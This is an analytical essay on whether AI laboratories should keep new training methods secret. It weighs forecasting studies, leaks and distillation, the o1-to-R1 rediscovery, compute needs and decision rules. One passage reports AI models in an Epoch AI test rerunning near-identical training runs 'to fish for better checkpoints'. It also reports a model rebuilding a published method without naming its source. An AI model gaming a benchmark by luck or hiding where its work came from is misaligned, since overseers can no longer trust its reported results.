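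### Why the biggest gains look smaller in advance

A secrecy decision requires a forecast of how much better an idea is, not just which of two ideas is better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecast in October in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had three AI models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Half the requests were for improvements, and half were for plausible changes that would make the results worse. The models then carried out their own proposals. Five models, including the three that made the proposals, predicted the new scores after seeing the code and the proposed change. Nineteen ideas failed to run or didn't get a usable prediction, which left 269.

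The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Always answering "hurt" would have been right a little under 60 per cent of the time, going by how the models' proposals turned out.

Bansal and colleagues judged the predicted sizes by plotting each prediction against the real result and drawing the straight line that best fits the points.

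R-squared measures how closely the points follow the line. It is 1 if they all lie on it, and 0 if predictions and results are unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, so the real results account for about half the variation in its predictions. The other models scored between 0.13 and 0.41. If the results follow a bell curve, a forecaster with an R-squared of 0.49 who picks the idea they rate highest out of many will get, on average, about 70 per cent of the gain from the best one (the square root of 0.49 is 0.7).

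The slope is how much the prediction rises when the real effect grows by one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical spread of results on the same task. With a slope of 1, predictions would grow as fast as the real effects. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61, so when a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the model predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Every model had a slope below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all of them underestimate large effects.

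The models weren't being too cautious, though. If a forecaster can see that ten ideas are promising but can't tell which one is exceptional, it should predict a good result for all ten, which will be too low for the exceptional one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R-squared of 0.49 would have a slope of only 0.49. Claude Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, too bold. When it predicted a change of one unit, the real change averaged about 0.8 (0.49 divided by 0.61).

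A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated and still underestimate nearly every exceptional method. This is a serious problem for secrecy because a few methods provide most of the value. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and the corrected scaling rule accounted for most of the progress they could explain. A laboratory loses little by wrongly publishing or hiding a small trick, but it could lose its lead by misjudging the next transformer.

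Suppose a laboratory relies on a forecaster like Claude Opus 5.5 and withholds every method with a predicted gain of at least two units. The average prediction would reach two units only for methods with an actual gain of at least about 3.3, so the laboratory would release most methods worth between two and three. It could lower the threshold, but it would then withhold many more ordinary methods, because most methods with fairly high predicted gains are only fairly good.

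Individual errors can also be large. GPT-6 Astra, trying to make the dog-breed program worse, proposed constraining its initial classifier ten times more strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that this would make the program worse by 1.29 units, but the program improved by one unit. The R-squared of Claude Opus 5.5's predictions was 0.94 for sorting abusive comments and 0.39 for dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues didn't test human forecasters, and their programs had to finish within 15 minutes, so their results can't show how well anyone predicts the effect of a change to a frontier model. They also ran each idea only once, so some of the largest results were probably partly luck. This makes the slope look lower than it would over repeated runs.

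### Experts in other fields

Behavioural scientists have tested their own predictions with megastudies, large experiments that test many ways of changing people's behaviour at once, using the same measure. *Megastudies*, a review of the method, describes one in which 30 scientists from 15 American universities designed 54 programmes to get 61,293 people to exercise more. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45 per cent of the programmes increased weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one offered a tiny reward to people who came back after missing a workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

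Experts did better on some questions in a 2024 experiment on climate change messages, which ran in 63 countries. According to *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, academics predicted better than the public how each message would affect people's beliefs and their support for policies. But neither group could predict which messages would get people to act, which the experiment measured with a task that led to tree planting. The study judged predictions against simple rules, such as assuming that no message has any effect.

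Website designers face a problem closer to that of AI engineers, since they choose between small changes to a complicated system. Companies evaluate these changes with A/B tests, which randomly show visitors different versions of a page. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) cites research finding that only 10 to 20 per cent of the changes experts design turn out to be improvements, even at companies that test a great deal. Dooskin asked 15 experts to predict the winners of real tests. Their predictions were no better than chance, although they agreed with one another much more than chance would explain. He calculates that together they provided about as much independent information as two people would. His company sells AI forecasts of these tests, which gives him a reason to make human experts look weak, but he reports that its AI judge also barely beat chance.

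His result suggests why majority voting didn't make Wen's experts accurate. Adding voters helps when their mistakes differ, but people who read the same papers and follow the same fashions tend to make the same mistakes. A review board's unanimous opinion of a method may therefore be no better evidence than the opinion of one well-read member.

Results from the natural sciences are more encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts answered about 20 per cent correctly, and AI models between 14 and 26 per cent. These scores look worse than those of Wen's experts, but many of the questions asked for a number or a written answer, which is hard to get right by guessing.

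The experts also rated how predictable each result would be without running the experiment. Their predictions were correct about 5 per cent of the time for the results they rated least predictable and about 80 per cent of the time for those they rated most predictable. The models were correct about 20 per cent of the time, however predictable they rated the result.

If AI researchers can also tell which of their predictions are reliable, a laboratory could rely on its reviewers' confident judgements and run experiments to settle the rest. Wen's experts picked a winner and gave a reason but didn't say how sure they were, so their test can't show whether they knew which answers were guesses.

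### Would insiders do better?

The people who decide whether to withhold a method know much more than Wen's experts did, because they can see the code and the results of hundreds of failed experiments. Wen's experts worked from a summary and had nine minutes.

Private results seem to improve predictions a great deal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. They asked a language model to rank new changes by how much each would help, then scored its ranking against the real one, with 1 meaning the two orders matched and 0 meaning they were unrelated. The model averaged 0.51 with only its general knowledge and 0.77 when it was also given the records of earlier experiments on the same system.

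Records from other systems helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate set of tests. In one system, Wang and colleagues tried 13 different models as forecasters, and the weakest model with the records slightly outperformed the strongest without them. A mediocre forecaster inside a laboratory may therefore predict better than an excellent one outside it, so the laboratory's log of failed experiments may be worth protecting.

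Experience with one system can mislead people working on another. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple statistical method that predicts a new change will do about as well as the most similar past changes. It predicted that a variant of Muon, a training technique, would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, so the variant couldn't add the same gain, and it made the model worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly, even without any records. All the models Wang and colleagues trained from scratch were tiny by current standards, so the records can't show how well experience with small models carries over to large ones.

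Even a forecaster with private results can't predict perfectly, because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments and scores from the same project. They estimated the random variation by running 24 experiments nine times each. Simply assuming that the next score will equal the last one gives errors about three times as large as this variation alone would cause. The models had closed about half the gap between this naive forecast and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 per cent of it by late 2030.

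Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to compete in designing experiments, not to forecast results. The strongest of them first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A laboratory that doesn't measure this variation may end up keeping a method secret when its apparent advantage was due to chance.

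Running a small experiment is often better than thinking harder about a prediction. In *AI Research Preference Models*, a study from Meta, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) helped an AI research agent choose which of its many ideas to run in full. The agent scored 0.684 on research tasks without help, 0.711 when a language model chose by reasoning alone, and 0.729 when that model could also run small pilot experiments. The gains are modest, and small tests like these misled MiniMax.

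None of these studies tested the staff of a leading AI company on their own unpublished methods. The closest evidence about people with inside knowledge comes from medicine. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the doctors and scientists leading new clinical trials how likely their own trial was to succeed (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*). For the 104 trials with results, the leaders had given an average chance of 59.6 per cent, but 43.3 per cent succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.25, the same as they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. They were far worse at predicting delays. On average, they gave their trial a 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, but 13 per cent did.

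The trial leaders' forecasts did help distinguish successful trials from unsuccessful ones. If one of each is picked at random, there is a 76 per cent chance that the leader of the successful trial gave the higher forecast. But the leaders' optimism cancelled out this advantage, at least as measured by the Brier score. Only about one in six of the investigators whom Benjamin and colleagues approached replied, so the rest may have been more or less realistic.

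An AI laboratory whose staff were equally optimistic would wrongly flag many of its own methods as important. It could still miss an exceptional one, because people can overrate their projects on average but underrate the few that turn out to be extraordinary.

Testing the methods before deciding creates the opposite error, which is to overestimate the winner. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) warns that the best performer in a large experiment probably owes part of its lead to luck, and recommends adjusting its measured effect downwards. A laboratory that tries a hundred tricks on small models and keeps secret the one with the largest gain should expect a smaller gain in a repeat test.

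## How soon do others find an AI method that has been withheld?

An AI company that withholds a method has it to itself until a rival steals it, hires someone who knows it, infers it from the company's products or rediscovers it. Better security can slow leaks but not rediscovery.

Secret methods can leak when researchers change jobs, which is easy to overlook. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to a US Senate committee in April 2026 that a secret method often amounts to a few sentences, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Even if he took no documents and kept every promise of confidentiality, he could still remember which experiments had failed.

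Toner also listed three recent thefts. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. The other two involved chip designs at Google and training data at Mercor, a supplier to the leading companies. Only the first involved methods, though a company may never notice that someone has copied a few sentences describing one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for outsiders to obtain an insight. The experts they consulted thought that those that relied on people, such as spying and careless conversation, were highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. Stealing a trained model also exposes some of the methods behind it.

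A rival can also gain some of a model's ability without learning the method behind it, by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. Toner cites a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. She thinks distillation probably isn't the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that public information doesn't show how much it helps.

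Rediscovery is harder to observe than a leak, because a rival who finds the same method and keeps it secret leaves no public evidence. The best-documented case involves reasoning models, which work through problems step by step.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

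Outsiders had to guess the rest. Many suspected tree search, in which a program explores branching lines of reasoning and pursues the promising ones, as AlphaGo did with moves in Go. Another guess was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. This guess was reasonable because OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* had reported in May 2023 that scoring each step worked better on maths problems than scoring only the final answer.

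DeepSeek and Alibaba both previewed reasoning models in November 2024, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released a finished one, R1, with a paper explaining how it worked. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a simpler method than most people had expected. They started with a large model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in maths and coding. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded attempts for having the right answer and the right layout, without grading the steps in between, and training made the better-than-average attempts more likely.

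On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, close to the 74.4 per cent scored by o1's September version. The finished R1, which had further training and some worked examples, scored 79.8 per cent, while o1's December version scored 79.2. R1 scored lower than o1 on some tests of science and programming.

The team had also tried both of the methods that outsiders suspected, and listed them as unsuccessful attempts. Process reward models failed because it is hard to define a single step of general reasoning or tell whether it is correct, and because the model in training learns to exploit the reward model. Tree search failed because a language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a chess player has moves, and because the team couldn't train a model to judge unfinished answers well enough. Guo and colleagues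 cautioned that others might still get these approaches to work.

DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1, whereas the secrets of GCHQ and IBM lasted between about three and sixteen years. OpenAI hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found the same one. But this hardly matters commercially, because a different method that performs as well also ends OpenAI's advantage.

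The 130 days start when OpenAI showed that the method worked, but OpenAI had it before then. Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, and on its successor, Strawberry, which became o1, in July 2024. If Q* already contained the main idea, OpenAI had it for about 14 months before R1 appeared.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Days after R1's release, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. If DeepSeek trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, the 130-day gap would be very weak evidence of how quickly others can rediscover a method, because it would reflect copying.

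In a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They wrote that they had trained it only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and denied including such answers on purpose. The version in *Nature* makes a similar admission, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*.

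OpenAI's answers could have helped more than it sounds. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that the training works when the right answer is already among the underlying model's most likely guesses, and then moves that answer to the top. If OpenAI's answers improved those guesses, some of R1's ability came from OpenAI.

DeepSeek probably didn't get its method from OpenAI. Its model's AIME score rose by 55 points while the model was learning from its own attempts, which a program checked. DeepSeek couldn't have copied o1's raw reasoning from the product, because OpenAI hid it. DeepSeek had also published the learning algorithm it used in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. But outsiders can't audit the training data, so they have to rely on DeepSeek's statement that it didn't deliberately copy.

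OpenAI had good reason to hide the reasoning, because imitation worked far better than rediscovery for a company with a small model. When DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning to a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME. Another model of that size, trained to imitate 800,000 examples prepared with R1, scored 72.6 per cent.

### What a successful product gives away

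Before R1, researchers had tried process reward models, reinforcement learning and search, but none of the work DeepSeek's team reviewed had matched o1. Once o1 was on sale, a team whose first attempt at reinforcement learning did badly could no longer conclude that the idea was wrong, because OpenAI had shown that some version of it worked and had published the scores to aim for. It therefore made sense to spend money on a second attempt.

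Revealing that a method works therefore gives rivals a lot of information, as did the 1960 newspaper reports that American officials took the centrifuge seriously. But that information can't have been all that led DeepSeek to R1. DeepSeek was working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 appeared, and might have reached R1 without it, only later. Rivals can also reach the same result at about the same time without a product to prompt them. Anthropic's model found its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days before OpenAI announced its own.

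OpenAI kept its failures secret as well as its success. If its researchers had tried step-by-step marking and dropped it, other laboratories spent time on an approach that OpenAI knew to be disappointing, while a promising OpenAI paper on it from 2023 was still available. Nobody outside the company knows whether that happened. DeepSeek's list of failures took little effort to publish and saved others from starting with no information. However, a published failure can also discourage people from pursuing a good idea, as Minsky and Papert's remarks on neural networks may have done.

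This gives the company a reason to hide its failures. A rival who learns that some method works still has to find it among several candidates, and each one it can rule out brings it closer. Hiding failures is mostly wasteful for everyone else, since others may repeat the same failed work.

### How much hardware does rediscovery need?

A withheld method would stay exclusive for longer if only a few companies had enough computing power to run the experiments that lead to it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing power went into developing each.

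About half of the innovations needed hardware no more powerful than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Measured by total computing instead, about half needed no more than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer was among those that needed the least computing. By Barnett's figures, the eight chips its inventors used had, together, less than a tenth of the power of one H100, and one H100 running at full speed could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about 11 hours.

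Many universities and start-ups can get eight such chips, and the number of groups searching strongly affects how soon a method is found. Suppose each capable group has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular method in a given year. If five groups could find it, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). With a hundred groups, it is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The second figure is probably too high, because real groups read the same papers and overlook the same ideas, but secrecy is still much weaker when many groups can afford to test a method.

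Barnett's estimate leaves out failed experiments and preliminary work that never reached a paper, so finding these methods took more compute than it suggests. Researchers short of chips, though, might have managed with less. The list also includes only published methods used in an open model. It can't include a method that a company has successfully kept secret, and such methods may well have taken more compute to find.

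An experiment that takes little compute can still be hard to think of. Many people had the hardware to test a transformer in 2016, but the architecture wasn't published until 2017.

### Methods that need large tests

To rediscover a method, researchers must have the idea and then recognise that it is important. Scher points out that the second step often needs far more computing power, because small experiments are a poor guide to what works at scale. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a rival with eight chips could have found it and seen it only as a useful improvement.

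The corrected rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and the amount of its training text took longer to appear. OpenAI published the faulty version in January 2020, and DeepMind published the correction in March 2022, after training more than 400 models. If another company had found the right rule in 2020 and kept it secret, it might have been the only one to know it for two years. Outsiders could have gotten only indirect clues from its finished models.

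R1 falls between the two. Its method was simple, but it scored 47.0 per cent with a small underlying model and 71.0 per cent with DeepSeek's largest. Only a few organisations had a model that large and that good in 2024, so most of the thousands of researchers who could have thought of the method couldn't have seen how well it worked.

The experiments are also getting bigger. Barnett found that the total computing behind a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will come from a laboratory with around 1,000 H100s. That would shut out most universities, although it is only a hundredth to a tenth of the hardware companies used to train the leading models of 2025. Part of the growth may reflect researchers using the chips they have, in which case the number who could rediscover a method will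 shrink more slowly than the trend suggests.

### Can AI models reinvent a method?

AI models could greatly increase the number of searchers, if they can do the searching. The research group Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by giving two models 3,000 hours each of computing on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a way to improve a trained model that would beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The existing method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

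Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but it achieved only 15 per cent of SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from older techniques that Sol already knew. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to do well.

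The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, probably because the SDPO paper was in their training data rather than because they were more inventive. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text.

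*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In its experiment, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

These tests suggest that, in 2026, a company with a clever training method faces little risk from a rival who simply asks an AI model to find it. But they cover very few methods, and they leave out the more realistic threat of a skilled team using such models to run far more experiments than it could alone. Models are also improving quickly enough that Epoch AI plans to repeat its test.

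Unlike the o1 case, the SDPO case shows that a written description wasn't enough for these models, which failed even with the paper in hand. Published accounts of the calutron likewise left out some of the skill needed to run one. A method may therefore stay partly exclusive after its main idea gets out, at least until others learn the practical details. But publication now also spreads a method through the next generation of models, which learn it imperfectly and bring it to people who have never read the paper.

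### How far behind are the rivals?

People often use the gap between companies' best models as a guide to how long a secret lasts. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap between open and closed models is probably smaller because the open models included those of Meta, an American company that led its Chinese competitors for part of that time.

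The leading American companies are even closer together. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic trailed by about half the gain between OpenAI's two models, and it was ahead in software engineering. The index doesn't give the gap in months.

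| Gap | Length | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| From o1's preview to R1 | 130 days | Public release dates |
| From o1's December version to R1 | 34 days | Public release dates |
| From OpenAI's discovery to R1 | Perhaps 14 months | Guess from press reports about Q* |
| Best open models behind best closed ones | About 3 months | Measured, but from test scores |
| Chinese models behind American ones | About 7 months | Measured, but from test scores |
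| How long a withheld insight keeps its value | Weeks to years | Judgement of the RAND team |

The test scores measure how good the models are, which depends on more than methods. A company can trail because it has fewer chips or worse data, even if its methods are better than the leader's. It can also catch up with methods that nobody withheld. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five, and the other 12 came from other people's published work. We can also tell little from released models about what companies are using internally, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

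The companies themselves could measure a gap in methods fairly easily, because each knows when it first got a method to work and can see when a rival publishes the same idea. A list of those pairs of dates, even for methods that no longer matter, would be much better evidence than any of the figures above, but no leading company seems to have published one.

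## How should unreliable prediction change the decision to withhold?

A laboratory with a new training method doesn't know whether the method will matter, how much harm it could do, or how soon rivals will find it. The laboratory still has to decide whether to withhold the method, because delaying the decision keeps it secret.

### A simple rule

A laboratory should withhold a method when the chance that it matters, times the harm that secrecy would prevent each month, times the months before others find it, exceeds the cost of withholding. In symbols, withhold when

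p × h × t > c

Here p is the chance that the method matters, h is the monthly harm that secrecy prevents if the method matters, t is the number of months before others find it, and c is the loss from withholding it. That loss includes the credit, scrutiny and improvements the laboratory gives up, and the benefits other people would have had from the method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 5 per cent, the harm is 100 units a month, others will find the method in 6 months and the loss from withholding is 20 units. The left side is 0.05 × 100 × 6, or 30, which is more than 20, so the laboratory should withhold. If the chance is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 and the laboratory should publish. The decision changes at a chance of about 3.3 per cent.

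Nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one. Even if a laboratory had a record of 100 similar methods, the difference between two successes and five could easily be luck. A mistake about time can change the decision too. At a 5 per cent chance, the decision changes at four months, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 only slightly later than that, 130 days after the o1 preview. The errors also multiply, so a laboratory that overestimates the chance, the harm and the time by half each will get an answer more than three times the correct one.

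A wrong decision near the tipping point does little damage, though. A laboratory that believes the probability is 5 per cent when it is really 2 gives up 20 units to prevent an expected harm of 12, so it loses 8. If it believes 2 per cent and the truth is 5, it publishes and loses 10. But if it believes 2 per cent and the truth is 50, it publishes and causes an expected harm of 300 to save 20. It should therefore worry less about small errors in its estimates than about methods it may have badly misjudged.

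The rule treats the loss from secrecy as a lump sum, but much of it builds up month by month, because people go without the method's benefits for as long as it stays secret. If all of it built up this way, the number of months would cancel out, and the laboratory would only need to compare the expected monthly harm from publishing with the monthly loss from secrecy. The forecast of when others will find the method matters only because some costs are one-off, such as the cost of building a secure facility.

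### Reviewing a thousand methods

Large laboratories decide whether to withhold each of many methods, most of which won't matter. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 methods, of which 20 matter, and its reviewers withhold 60 per cent of the methods that matter and 20 per cent of the rest. They catch 12 and miss 8, and needlessly withhold 196 others. Reviewers with no skill who withheld 20 per cent of all methods would catch only 4 and also needlessly withhold 196.

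Of the 208 methods the skilled reviewers flagged, only 12 matter, or about 6 per cent. Withholding all 208 is still worthwhile, because 6 per cent is above the tipping point of 3.3 per cent. Unflagged methods each have about a 1 per cent chance of mattering, so the laboratory should publish them.

The next table, also with invented numbers, applies the same costs to four policies and shows how the result changes if the methods that matter are more harmful. Each gain is the harm prevented minus the cost of withholding, compared with publishing everything.

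| Policy | Methods withheld | Of which matter | Gain at 100 units of harm a month | Gain at 200 | Gain at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled reviewers | 208 | 12 | 3,040 | 10,240 | 31,840 |
| Reviewers with no skill | 200 | 4 | −1,600 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Withhold everything | 1,000 | 20 | −8,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Reviewers with no skill are never the best choice, because the laboratory does better by publishing everything if the harm is low and by withholding everything if it is high. Skilled reviewers are the best choice until the harm reaches about 330 units a month, when their eight misses do too much harm.

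A laboratory therefore needs to know how well its own reviewers predict which methods will work. The experts who tried to pick the better idea from pairs of published ones did no better than chance. People with access to a laboratory's own experiments may do better, but nobody has published a test of them. The table probably also understates the loss from withholding everything, because it counts each method separately, while researchers build on one another's work.

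### Who is delayed by secrecy?

Secrecy can increase harm, because defenders read papers too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) found that whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders depends heavily on how easily defenders can fix the problem.

Publishing a flaw in software often helps defenders. The maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Door locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear technology favours attackers even more. Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of uranium enrichment, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

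Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often more like research on locks than on software, because the weaknesses it exposes can be hard to fix. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people trust familiar voices, a useful habit that no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion covers only part of the decision about whether to publish.

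Their examples also fit some methods better than others. A fraudster can use voice imitation immediately. A method that halves the computing power needed for training helps both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends on which side has the greater shortage of chips.

Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A government with a large laboratory might discover the method on its own, and a lone criminal couldn't carry out an expensive training recipe, so keeping the recipe secret mainly delays those in between.

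Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The paper is about releasing whole trained models, but the reasoning also applies to methods. Adversaries and defenders each develop, steal or buy a substitute for the withheld model after a random delay. In the baseline case, this delay averages 1.05 years for well-resourced adversaries and 1.43 years for scattered defenders. The chance of having a substitute after a year of secrecy would be 61 per cent for an adversary and 50 per cent for a defender. Immediate release would therefore help the defender more, assuming the model is equally useful to both.

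Commey stresses that this doesn't make release the better policy. Opportunistic criminals have hardly any other way to get the model, so release gives them nearly its full benefit, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, and each came out best for some values of the inputs. The results depended strongly on the range of values Commey allowed, and Commey assumed the delays rather than measuring them.

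A single estimate of how long a secret will last is too crude for a laboratory to rely on. A secret that a rival company learns in four months may stay hidden from a small criminal group for years, and even longer from a hospital that would have used it to protect its computers.

### The value of waiting

A laboratory can publish a withheld method later, but it can't undo publication, so it has a reason to wait even with some methods that it should publish under the simple rule.

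Suppose the laboratory could run a one-month test on the method with a 2 per cent chance of mattering, and the test would settle the question. Withholding the method loses 3.3 units each month. If the test shows that the method doesn't matter, which is 98 per cent likely, the laboratory will publish it, having lost 3.3 units. If the test shows that it does matter, the laboratory will withhold it for the full six months, losing 20 units to prevent 600 units of harm.

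| Choice | Expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold for six months | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Wait a month for the test, then decide | 3.7 | 12 | 8.3 |

Waiting is the best of the three choices as long as the test takes less than about three and a half months. If the test detects only half the methods that matter, the gain from waiting falls to about 3.5 units, but waiting is still better than publishing immediately.

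The benefit of waiting to publish comes from testing the approach in the meantime, so a laboratory that waits without planning to learn anything gets mostly the drawbacks of delay. The test also has to be informative. MiniMax's small experiments were misleading about how its hybrid model would perform at larger scale, and a similar test would be little help in deciding whether to publish.

A delay can also give defenders time to prepare. In Commey's model, an early release to selected defenders gives them an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average and the public release comes after six, they get that head start about 74 per cent of the time, using Commey's baseline figure for adversaries. Anthropic and OpenAI are making a similar bet with their cryptographic findings.

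There are three good replies to the argument for waiting.

Withholding a method also causes irreversible harm. If a better training method would improve medical diagnosis, some patients whom it could have saved will die during the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could greatly reduce deaths, even a modest delay would matter a lot to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care more about avoiding a catastrophe that prevents them from existing. The argument for waiting still holds because the laboratory can end a delay early, but each month of delay may do much more harm than the laboratory assumes.

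A secret also loses value while the laboratory waits. If others take six months on average to find a method, and are equally likely to find it in any month, there is a 39 per cent chance that someone will find it within three months. A careful test may therefore finish too late to be useful. AI could shorten the time others need. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it. Tao fears that researchers will respond by no longer sharing promising ideas, which would do long-term damage to the field.

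Finally, temporary secrecy tends to become permanent. GCHQ kept its work on public-key encryption secret until December 1997, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman announced the same idea. Work stays secret by default until somebody takes responsibility for releasing it. New reasons for secrecy can also replace the original one. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies might hold back even their safety research because publishing it could help less careful rivals catch up. They might also prefer to wait until the public cares more about safety and will give them more credit.

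Setting a release date in advance would help with this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a form of delayed release in which researchers immediately announce that the work exists and why they did it, and publish the materials later. If the work is a training method, however, rivals could learn a lot from the announcement alone, as they did from OpenAI's preview of o1.

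### When any laboratory can publish

When several laboratories have the same method, it stays secret only if all of them withhold it.

Suppose five laboratories have a method that would do more harm than good if published. Each judges the matter carefully but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. For N laboratories that each have a chance p of making this mistake, the formula is

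1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Here the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, even if all five want only what is best for the world. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

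In the paper's model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors are typically about 1 in size, a single agent has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. Agents can compensate by demanding stronger evidence. In a version where the typical action is neither good nor bad, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1, whereas a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero.

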